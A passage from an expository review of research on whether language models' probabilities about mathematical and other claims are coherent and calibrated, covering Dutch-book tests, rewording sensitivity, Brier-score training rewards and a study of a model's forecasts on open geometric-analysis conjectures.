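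Almost all the items are true, so a model that always answered TRUE would never flip. To check for this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and reworded those too. They ran this control on Sonnet and Haiku. Rewording flipped the answer on 12.8% of the true theorems that Sonnet knew and 39.6% of those that Haiku knew. For the false versions that each model had correctly rejected, the rates were 6.7% and 14.6%. Rewording therefore led both models to deny a known theorem more often than to accept a false one, which a tendency to answer TRUE cannot explain.

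Another limitation is that the experiment recorded answers rather than credences, so a flip could mean that a credence fell from 0.51 to 0.49 or from 0.99 to 0.01. Thomas and Thomas partly addressed this by sampling eight answers to each item. For 35.4% of the theorems Haiku knew, some rewording cut the share of correct answers to a quarter or less, so random variation between runs explains few of its flips. But a model that always picks the more likely answer can go from 100% "true" to 0% when its credence crosses 0.5. Finding out how far the credences moved would require repeating the experiment with probabilities.

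Results on a harder set of 100 theorems and 811 items suggest that written working helps models answer consistently across wordings. Accuracy on this set ranged from 38% to 81%. For each theorem, Thomas and Thomas computed the spread of a model's answers as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of wordings it got right. The spread is 0 if the model got every wording right or every wording wrong, and 0.5 if it got half of them right. The average spread across models was 0.22 on the hard theorems and 0.10 on the easier 50. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, had the lowest spreads on the hard theorems (0.173 and 0.176), but had no such advantage on the easier ones. The other models could write at most 20 tokens, which left almost no room for working.

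All nine models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Finding the largest sure profit

Checking claims two at a time misses some incoherence. Suppose a model gives probability 0.20 to "n is divisible by 6" and 0.70 to each of "n is divisible by 3" and "n is divisible by 2". These probabilities are consistent with each entailment, since 0.20 is below 0.70. But two claims with probability 0.70 must both be true with probability at least 0.40, and a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6, so the first claim should also have probability at least 0.40. If each ticket pays $1 when its claim is true, a bettor can buy the ticket on 6 for 20 cents and sell the tickets on 3 and 2 for $1.40 together. She collects $1.20 up front and owes at most $1 net whatever n is, so she gains at least 20 cents.

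| n | She collects | She pays out | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 6 | $1 | $2 | $0.20 |
| Divisible by 3 only | $0 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Divisible by 2 only | $0 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Divisible by neither | $0 | $0 | $1.20 |

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the best bets of this kind for any finite list of claims. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) They list every case that logic allows and set Mᵢⱼ to 1 if claim i is true in case j and to 0 if it is false. The model's probability for claim i is pᵢ, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if she sells. A linear program, a standard method for optimising weighted sums under limits, then finds the bets that solve

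maximise over b: min over cases j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor tries to maximize her worst-case profit, and the limit stops her from multiplying that profit by betting more. In the example she trades a third of a ticket on each claim, for a sure profit of 0.067. Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the distance to coherence. Changing each of the three probabilities by 0.067, to 0.267, 0.633 and 0.633, makes them coherent, and they can't be made coherent if every change is smaller than that.

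Their own claims were about stock returns. A model received 60 days of a stock's returns, usually without its name, and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or in a combination of them. That gives 14 claims, and the model answered each in a separate conversation. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, which allows a sure profit of 0.011.

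The average sure profit across 100 combinations of stock and date ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of 15 models. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

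Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes from the user to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, and some of them increased its incoherence about tenfold. A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects, and even a mention of morning coffee had a measurable one. Little of this was due to chance, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats. When the model received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared.

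### What would a mathematical version need?

Tomorrow's return can fall in any of the four ranges, so the list of cases is uncontroversial. In mathematics, however, n is a definite number, so only one row of the table is logically possible. Suppose n is 10. If the program lists only that case, the bettor does best by selling one ticket on "n is divisible by 3" for 70 cents. Her sure profit is 0.70, which is the model's largest error. A test of full coherence over mathematics is therefore a test of accuracy and requires the answer key.

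A fair test would have to list the cases that the model hasn't yet ruled out, as Hacking's approach requires. A researcher could choose claims that the model can't settle but that are linked by rules it can recognise, such as divisibility claims about a number too large to compute. She could ask the model separately whether divisibility by 6 implies divisibility by 3, and test only the entailments that it accepts.

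She would also have to have the model do the same amount of working before each answer, because a model may reasonably give 0.50 to "n is divisible by 6" before it calculates n and 0 to "n is divisible by 3" afterwards.

Equivalent wordings can enter the program as separate claims, as in Dragonevskiy's standard. If a model gives one wording a probability of 0.80 and another 0.60, the sure profit is 0.10. Andrews recommends counting such differences as violations. He also suggests giving the model the same role for every question in a set, because it isn't clear that answers from different roles should agree.

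The method is especially useful for mathematics because it doesn't require known outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar used it on returns two, five and ten years ahead, which are still unknown, and found sure profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Researchers could also apply it to open conjectures.

### Products and negations

Other tests from 2026 check particular rules, and none of those described here uses mathematical claims. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tests the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), on two-step trivia questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model's confidence in the final answer should equal its probability for the right director times its probability for the birthplace given that director. It should also be no higher than the model's confidence in the birthplace when the prompt names the director.

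When probability was measured by answer frequency, a Qwen reasoning model broke the second requirement on 31.0% of the questions and missed the product by 0.257 on average. When it was measured by stated confidence, the model broke the requirement on only 4.9% and missed the product by 0.060. These figures are lower because the model almost always stated a confidence close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. A model that gave 1.00 for every claim would pass both tests but fail a test of negation.

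The 31.0% may overstate the incoherence, because the test assumes that the model already accepts the right first step. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. If it wrongly believes that Alice directed the film, and it has learned where Alice was born, it can give its answer a probability of 90%. If the prompt is then changed to include the fact that Bob was the director, and the model hasn't learned Bob's birthplace, its confidence should fall. This drop violates probability theory only if the model already believed that Bob was the director.

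*Beyond Calibration* tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent under negation. It uses 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. The questions include "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" The model's probabilities of "yes" to these two questions should sum to 1.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
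|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a model built to return probabilities | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

Qwen's token probabilities add up to too little and its stated probabilities to too much, although both come from the same model and questions. At least some of the incoherence must therefore come from how the researchers obtained the numbers. Jev did best on negation but was far from coherent elsewhere. Its probabilities for the three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average.

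A bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can also make a model's measured probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model's credence is 0.60 in a claim C and 0.40 in not-C, but a tendency to agree adds 0.10 to the probability of every "yes". A researcher would then measure 0.70 for C and 0.50 for not-C, which sum to 1.20 even though the underlying credences are coherent.

Such habits are strong in many models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, the model is told that someone will probably be at a party and asked whether it is true that he might be there. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracies on questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right. Only nine models did better than chance. Accuracy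 also differed by up to 64 percentage points between wordings of a negation, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". But Hasan and colleagues cite an experiment by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5 gave coherent numerical probabilities under one fixed prompt. The incoherence may therefore depend on the model and on whether the researcher asks for a number or a yes-or-no answer.

### Nearly coherent

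Exact coherence is hard to achieve with numbers that have several decimal places, so the distance from coherence is more informative than a pass or a fail. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this distance for 12 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that the model treated a statement as true, false or neither. Other probes did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P".

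At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the adjustments needed to make them coherent were typically small, with medians of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. (These are root-mean-square changes over nine probabilities, so they are not comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's sure profits.) Part of this agreement may come from how the probes were trained. Dies and colleagues used conditionals with labels that follow the same three-valued logic as the coherence test, so the probes could have learned some of the structure being tested.

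Their standard also differs from the usual axioms, because a conditional with a false antecedent counts as neither true nor false. That choice would matter a lot in mathematics, where people assert "if A then B" without knowing whether A is true.

### Does training on logical text make a model coherent?

Betz and Richardson tested this question in an earlier experiment, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (submitted in 2022, published in 2023). They trained 60 small models from scratch on texts in a tiny artificial language, where every sentence placed one of 200 objects before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts, each with consistent opinions about the order, though they partly disagreed with one another. To measure a model's credence, Betz and Richardson hid the word for "before" or "after" and took the probability the model gave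 to each.

The models' credences in a sentence and its negation summed to about 1, but this was nearly automatic because "before" and "after" were options for the same gap and both numbers came from one distribution. The models did worse when the test compared separate queries. They violated a form of the product rule, and some failed more than 15% of the checks on chains such as "a is before b, b is before c, so a is before c". Training on consistent texts had not made the models consistent, much as Dragonevskiy's later theorem about authors who disagree would suggest.

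Betz and Richardson then trained each model on texts it had written based on its own strongest beliefs. This reduced the violations of the product rule and of the chains. A model should give a sentence a probability of 1 when given premises that entail it, but the models still often gave less, especially when they had firmly rejected the sentence beforehand.

The check on chains was stricter than the probability axioms. It required the credence in the conclusion to be at least the product of the credences in the two premises, which is 0.49 if both are 0.70. The axioms require only 0.40, so a credence of 0.45 would fail the check despite being coherent. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the product requirement isn't a law of probability.

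### Irrational credences, bad measurement or no credences?

When a model fails a fair test, its credences may conflict, the method may have measured coherent credences badly, or the model may have no credences. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* points out that a violation shows only that the beliefs are incoherent, the measurement doesn't reflect them, or both.

Bad measurement is the more likely explanation when two methods err in opposite directions on the same model, as they did with Qwen. It is also likely when rewording a statement without changing its meaning shifts the model's probability as much as a logical operation does. In *Beyond Calibration*, "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation error of 0.064. Jev's apparent trouble with negation may therefore be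 mostly sensitivity to wording.

The case that a model holds conflicting credences would be stronger if a violation persisted across several methods and many wordings, and if the model accepted the entailment it was violating. None of these experiments met all of those conditions for mathematical claims. Thomas and Thomas came closest, since they used real theorems and mostly simple rewordings, but they recorded verdicts rather than probabilities.

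GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions together, but this result is hard to interpret. The model might have coherent credences that it fails to use when it gets one question at a time, like the crossword solver who recognises "dreamt" only when someone mentions it. Or it might choose a few numbers and calculate the rest by addition and subtraction. Any model that has just printed 0.35 for a claim can print 0.65 for its negation, whatever it believes. So coherence within a single answer is much weaker evidence of credences than coherence across separate conversations. Coherence across conversations isn't conclusive either, since a program that always prints 0.5 also passes the negation test.

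Incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has no credences either. People's probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities tend to sum to more than 1, as Jev's did, and hardly anyone concludes that people lack degrees of belief. The size of the variation matters more. If a model's probability for a theorem stays between 0.68 and 0.73 in every wording and every conversation, "about 70% sure" summarises its behaviour well. If it ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, it reflects the prompt more than any opinion the model may have about the theorem.

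The distance to coherence can serve as a margin of error. For the model that gave 0.50 to "n is divisible by 6" and 0.35 to "n is divisible by 3", an observer could attribute a credence of 0.425 in both claims, give or take 0.075. For a model as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2 was about stock returns, the margin would be about 0.20, so "70% sure" could mean a credence from 50% to 90%.

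## Are models right as often as they say on problems with known answers?

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, so researchers also compare a model's confidence with an answer key. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. They then tested it on new kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for giving every answer the same confidence (lower is better). On multiplication and division it did no better than that constant (0.155 and 0.153). In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion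 parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. When they showed a model one of its own answers, the probability it assigned to "True" was well calibrated if the prompt included examples. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. These predictions separated easy from hard questions even on new kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated there. Later studies have found that models without special training state too much confidence on hard mathematics, and that training can remove much of the excess.

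### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) compared eleven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to reasoning models such as GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Only one of the six question sets tested logic, using puzzles from the American law school admission test. The models solved 58.6% of these puzzles and tended to be overconfident, while most were underconfident on science trivia and reading questions. The logic result is based on 86 of the original 230 puzzles because Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form.

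Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.4 plus half its accuracy. It would state 0.85 on problems it solves 90% of the time, which is too low, and 0.65 on problems it solves half the time, which is too high. Average overconfidence, such as a gap of nine points, therefore depends partly on how many hard problems the researcher includes.

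Michael and colleagues used a question outside mathematics so that they could vary only the difficulty. A model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from American life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability that their guess was within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%. For twenty years, they gave 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%. The five reasoning models' stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. This advantage may not carry over to proofs, because a model that remembers the life tables can calculate the right confidence, and no such tables exist for derivations.

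Small models' confidence also responds weakly to difficulty in school mathematics. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence on two sets of word problems. It solved 75.8% of the easier set with an ECE of 0.215, and 35.2% of the harder set with an ECE of 0.595. If the model was overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so its average confidence fell only from about 0.97 to 0.95 while its accuracy more than halved.

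Answer frequency over five runs was well calibrated on the easier set, with an ECE of 0.017, but much worse on the harder one, at 0.213. Xu and colleagues then used five prompts that encourage more or less caution, and learned from graded examples how reliable each prompt's numbers were. This gave an ECE of 0.028 on the easier set and 0.056 on the harder one. The stated numbers therefore contained usable information, but on a distorted scale that required graded examples to correct.

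### Confidence before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration*, an October 2026 study by Sahil Kale, tested two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 logic puzzles and 500 questions from the website Mathematics Stack Exchange. Each model gave one probability of being right before attempting each problem and another after seeing its own answer.

| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
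|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Sonnet's confidence before it started a mathematics problem did not predict whether it would find the right answer. Its confidence afterwards separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On logic, its calibration got worse after it worked on the problems, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472, well beyond the margins of error of about 0.05. Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty. But GPT-5.4 improved a great deal on the same puzzles, so working on a problem does not always have the same effect. Kale also limited every output to 450 tokens, a few hundred words, which may have cut off the working on long puzzles.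 The figures therefore describe confidence after a short attempt, and a model with room to check its solution might behave differently.

Working through a problem can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy, as an invented example shows. A model's first idea is right on 50 of 100 puzzles, and it gives each idea a confidence of 0.70. Working through the puzzles corrects 10 of the wrong ideas, but on the other 40 the model writes an orderly argument for a wrong answer. If it now states 0.95 whenever an argument looks orderly, its confidence rises by 25 points and its accuracy by 10. An orderly argument is poor evidence that an answer is right, because the model would have written a similar one for a wrong answer.

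Some experiments show models giving such arguments too much weight. In a small test on models that read images and text, Welch and colleagues asked a model to reason and answer again several times, with its earlier attempts still in the prompt. After one round, the model already gave its answer a probability close to 1, but its accuracy did not improve. Models can also give too much weight to another model's working. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge whether answers were correct. Weaker judges such as Qwen3-8B accepted more answers when they could also read the working, and on a hard set of mathematics problems they accepted far more answers than were correct.

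The evidence that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident is weak. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* presents a theory that predicts this effect, but when it tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.015 as the reasoning limit rose from about 128 to 2,048 tokens. The paper also reports average overconfidence above 0.25 at every limit, which is impossible with an ECE of 0.015. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with several solutions, where a model that stops early misses some.

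### Why right answers don't train confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this reward does not depend on the confidence the model states. On the chord problem, a run that ends with the correct answer, 16,796, earns 1 whether the stated confidence is 0.60 or 0.99. A run that ends with 4,862 earns 0 whether the stated confidence is 0.05 or 0.99.

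Calibration can still appear to improve. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, this kind of training raised accuracy on mathematics from 43.9% to 70.6% and lowered ECE from 0.472 to 0.199. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.91 both before and after training. If the model was overconfident throughout, that sum is its average stated confidence, so ECE fell because the model's answers got better while its confidence stayed about the same.

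Wagner and Abend's argument implies that a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its token probability on one answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested models on an exam covering many subjects. After training on correctness alone, 60.6% to 68.5% of the models' wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.99. Training with a Brier score cut this to between 0.3% and 1.2%.

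### A reward for reporting the true chance

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method that many later studies use. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = y − (y − c)².

The first term pays for a right answer, and the second subtracts the squared error of the Brier score. Suppose the answer has a chance q of being right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², so the expected reward is

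q[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)².

The last term is zero when c = q and lowers the reward for any other c. For q = 0.7, the numbers are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the penalty were the distance between y and c instead of its square, a right answer would earn c and a wrong one −c. The expected reward would be (2q − 1)c, or 0.4c here, so the model would do best by always stating a confidence of 1.

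The first term is also needed because, if the reward were only −(y − c)², the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With both terms, an honest report earns q² on average, so an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.49 and one with a 0.2 chance earns 0.04.

The reward R can also be understood as a bet. Suppose a user is offered a ticket at price p that pays $1 if the answer is right, and buys it only if p is no higher than c. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the user's profit, averaged over all prices from $0 to $1, is exactly half of R. With c = 0.7, the average profit is 45.5 cents if the answer is right, and the average loss is 24.5 cents if it is wrong. Training on R therefore prepares c for use by people with any level of caution.

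In the calculation, q is the success rate among answers that the model cannot distinguish from one another. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all would therefore do best by stating its overall success rate every time.

### The same few numbers

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compares several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. The first three columns of results are averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, and the last is an average over eight sets of other questions.

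| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 0.642 | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 |
| The same, after preparatory training on varied confidence | 0.672 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 |

Adding the Brier score more than halved the calibration error on mathematics without lowering accuracy. But all the training problems were mathematical, and the error stayed large on other subjects.

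The preparatory step addresses models' tendency to state high confidence whether their answers are right or wrong. Before training, three different models mostly stated one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5. Training with the Brier score as the reward did not remove this tendency. After that training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

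This happens because a reward can only affect numbers that the model prints. If it prints 0.95 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0.40 in the other, training can rarely reinforce 0.40, even though 0.40 would get a higher reward. The paper proves that how often the model already prints a value limits how strongly training can push on that value. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar problem on trivia questions. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps with a Brier-type reward, although the researchers had tuned these runs only lightly.

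In the preparatory step, the model attempts each problem 50 times, and its stated confidence in each attempt is then replaced with a target halfway between its success rate on that problem and the outcome of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right answers get 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20, so the average over all 50 is still 0.40. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target, so it already uses low values when the next stage starts.

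Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, H and L, that have no other use, and leave a slot for one of them at the end of each answer. The confidence is

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

This has the same form as the normalised bridge principle, but training gives the two tokens their meaning, so there are no synonyms or hedges to account for. The training algorithm can also adjust c directly, because c changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A written confidence such as 0.90 is sampled at random, so the algorithm can adjust it only through the reward it receives.

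In one training run, this readout had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933 on mathematics. Written confidence trained with the Brier score averaged 0.159 and 0.831. The readout offered 372 distinct cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, while written confidence offered about 15. When Fan and colleagues trained on code and tested on mathematics, the ECE was 0.117 for the readout and 0.170 for written confidence.

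They also got better results from models they had already trained by replacing the number a model printed with the average of the numbers it might have printed, weighted by their probabilities. For the model trained on correctness alone, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 but hardly changed the ECE (0.199 and 0.192). The averages distinguished good answers from bad ones better than the printed numbers did, but they were still too high overall.

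A Brier score for each answer may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) adds rewards that depend on how confidence compares across questions. With these rewards, removing the Brier term made little difference or even helped.

### What does good calibration prove?

A constant guess can be perfectly calibrated, like the earlier forecast of one third for every claim. In Lin and colleagues' test on multiplication and division, a constant guess had a lower average calibration error (0.085) than the trained model (0.190). Reporting the AUROC alongside the ECE exposes such a guess.

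A program can pass both checks using only the success rate for each type of question. If a model solves 95% of additions and 30% of long multiplications, a program that prints 0.95 or 0.30 according to the operation is calibrated and ranks answers fairly well, without using the answers themselves. Lin and colleagues used success rates by question type as training labels, and they acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. To test whether GPT-3 had learned only these rates, they compared it with a baseline that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. In this separate comparison, GPT-3 clearly beat the baseline on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.177. On questions with several right answers, the two were almost level (0.290 against 0.297).

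A model could also be calibrated without having a credence if it imitated a calibrated person. Lin and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely for GPT-3, whose strengths in arithmetic differ so much from people's that copying human confidence would not make it calibrated. The objection is more serious for models without confidence training. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. In the life expectancy test, 91.4% of the numbers from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, which Michael and colleagues attribute to imitation of human habits. But rounding alone is weak evidence that a model lacks a degree of belief, since people who have one round it too.

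Copying people cannot explain calibration that comes from a Brier-type reward, because the reward depends on whether the model's own answers are correct. The model might instead have learned to predict which problems systems like it get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues worried that their models had learned to judge a question's general difficulty rather than their own ability to answer it. They compared two models with different pretraining data and found that each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

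*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model's report about itself has to be more accurate than a report by another model with the same outside information. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied a similar idea to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on a model's internal activations after it had read a question to predict whether that model or another one would answer correctly. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's activations can help predict another's success. The decisive comparison therefore used only questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. A model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did on factual questions, but had no advantage on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models*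 (2025) also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness, even when they could see the answer.

So a model's confidence before it starts a mathematical problem may be little more than a judgment of difficulty that any similar model could make. The model could still have a credence in the answer it eventually reaches. Ashuach and colleagues read the activations before the model had done any working, when there was no derivation for it to have an opinion about. And a credence in "there are 16,796 pairings" is an opinion about chords, so it doesn't have to draw on private information. Others may be able to predict it, as a teacher can often predict which sums a student will doubt.

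Comparing different answers to the same problem is more informative. If a model judges only the problem's difficulty, it will report the same confidence for a run that ends in 16,796 and a run that ends in 4,862, but if it has a credence in each answer, its confidence should differ between them. The AUROC over a whole set of problems mixes the ability to judge difficulty with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so researchers would have to compute it within each problem, preferably on kinds of mathematics that the confidence training left out.

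Another useful test is to change the evidence. Kadavath and colleagues added hints to word problems and found that the model's predicted chance of success rose with good hints and responded sensibly to wrong or distracting ones. A fixed list of success rates by question type could not produce this result, but a good forecaster of the model's performance could, because good hints make success more likely.

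The usual calibration test also leaves out the answers that a model did not choose. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems and states 0.70 for each of its answers. Its ECE is 0. If it also states 0.70 when a researcher shows it a different answer to each problem, its probabilities for two incompatible answers to each problem add up to 1.40. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that models may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers after training with the Brier score. Such a model has learned to grade the answers it produces. One would want its numbers to be calibrated on the rejected answers too before attributing to it credences in the mathematical claims themselves.

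## How good are model forecasts about unsolved conjectures?

Unlike a solved problem, an open conjecture has no known answer that a model could have seen in training, but nobody can score a forecast about the conjecture until someone settles it. Khaitan and colleagues got results sooner by asking a model which open problems it could solve and then having it try.

### How 100 conjectures became 87

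On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Khaitan and colleagues had asked it for problems it was at least 50% confident of resolving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be obscure and half somewhat better known. The model gave each conjecture a probability, from 0.50 to 0.99, that it would find a complete proof or counterexample. It worked on all 100 until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it. All the counted solutions now have Lean proofs, though some of these assume geometric results that Lean's library lacks.

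Eight of the 100 conjectures were no longer open when the model gave its forecasts. The model had solved two itself while compiling the list, and mathematicians had solved the other six, five of which the list described as open. Khaitan and colleagues removed these eight and then five more with faulty statements. Three of the five didn't pose a clear true-or-false question. The other two were missing a condition, and the model had refuted them as written but not as intended.

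That left 87. The model solved nine of them, other researchers settled three, and 75 stayed open.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved by the model | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 10.3% |

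The forecasts add up to about 54 expected successes. They were too high in every band, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The exclusions made little difference. With all 100 conjectures, 13 of them successes, the Brier score is 0.346 instead of 0.351.

A comparison with simpler forecasters shows how bad a Brier score of 0.351 is.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model | 0.351 |
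| 0.5 for every conjecture | 0.250 |
| The overall success rate, 10.3%, for every conjecture | 0.093 |
| The success rate in the forecast's own band | 0.083 |

The last two forecasters use success rates that nobody knew in advance. They differ only slightly, so the model's ranking of the conjectures adds little to knowing the overall rate, even after a perfect correction for overconfidence. Still, the AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 conjectures that had forecasts of at least 0.75 (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

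Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. Its highest forecast among the 87 was 0.90, for a problem about minimal hypersurfaces. The model reduced the problem to a family of inequalities but could not prove them.

### How much of this would hold elsewhere?

The model's choice of problems doesn't excuse its overconfidence. If its forecasts had been calibrated, it would have solved about 60% of the conjectures to which it gave 0.60, even on a list it had selected by forecast. But the selection makes the result hard to generalise, because a model that searches a large literature for problems it can solve will tend to collect the ones it has misjudged. The model also had to find 100 problems with forecasts above 0.50, and nearly half its forecasts were just above that threshold, so it may have raised some of them to fill the list. The study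 contains no forecasts below 0.50, so it can't show whether the model solves 5% of the problems to which it gives 0.05.

Many of the problems were related. One argument solved two of them and another solved three, so the nine successes came from about six separate ideas. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, using the 92 that were open at the time of the forecasts, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906. That range includes 0.5, so the forecasts may have ordered the problems usefully by luck. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, since even the upper end of the interval for the success rate (18.5%) is far below the average forecast.

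Effort also varied across problems, and the study doesn't report how many attempts or tokens each one received. If the model worked longest on the problems it thought most promising, it would have solved more of those even if its forecasts were uninformative. The forecasts also lacked a fixed time horizon. The original list assumed several weeks of work by an investigator, whereas the paper describes one or two sessions.

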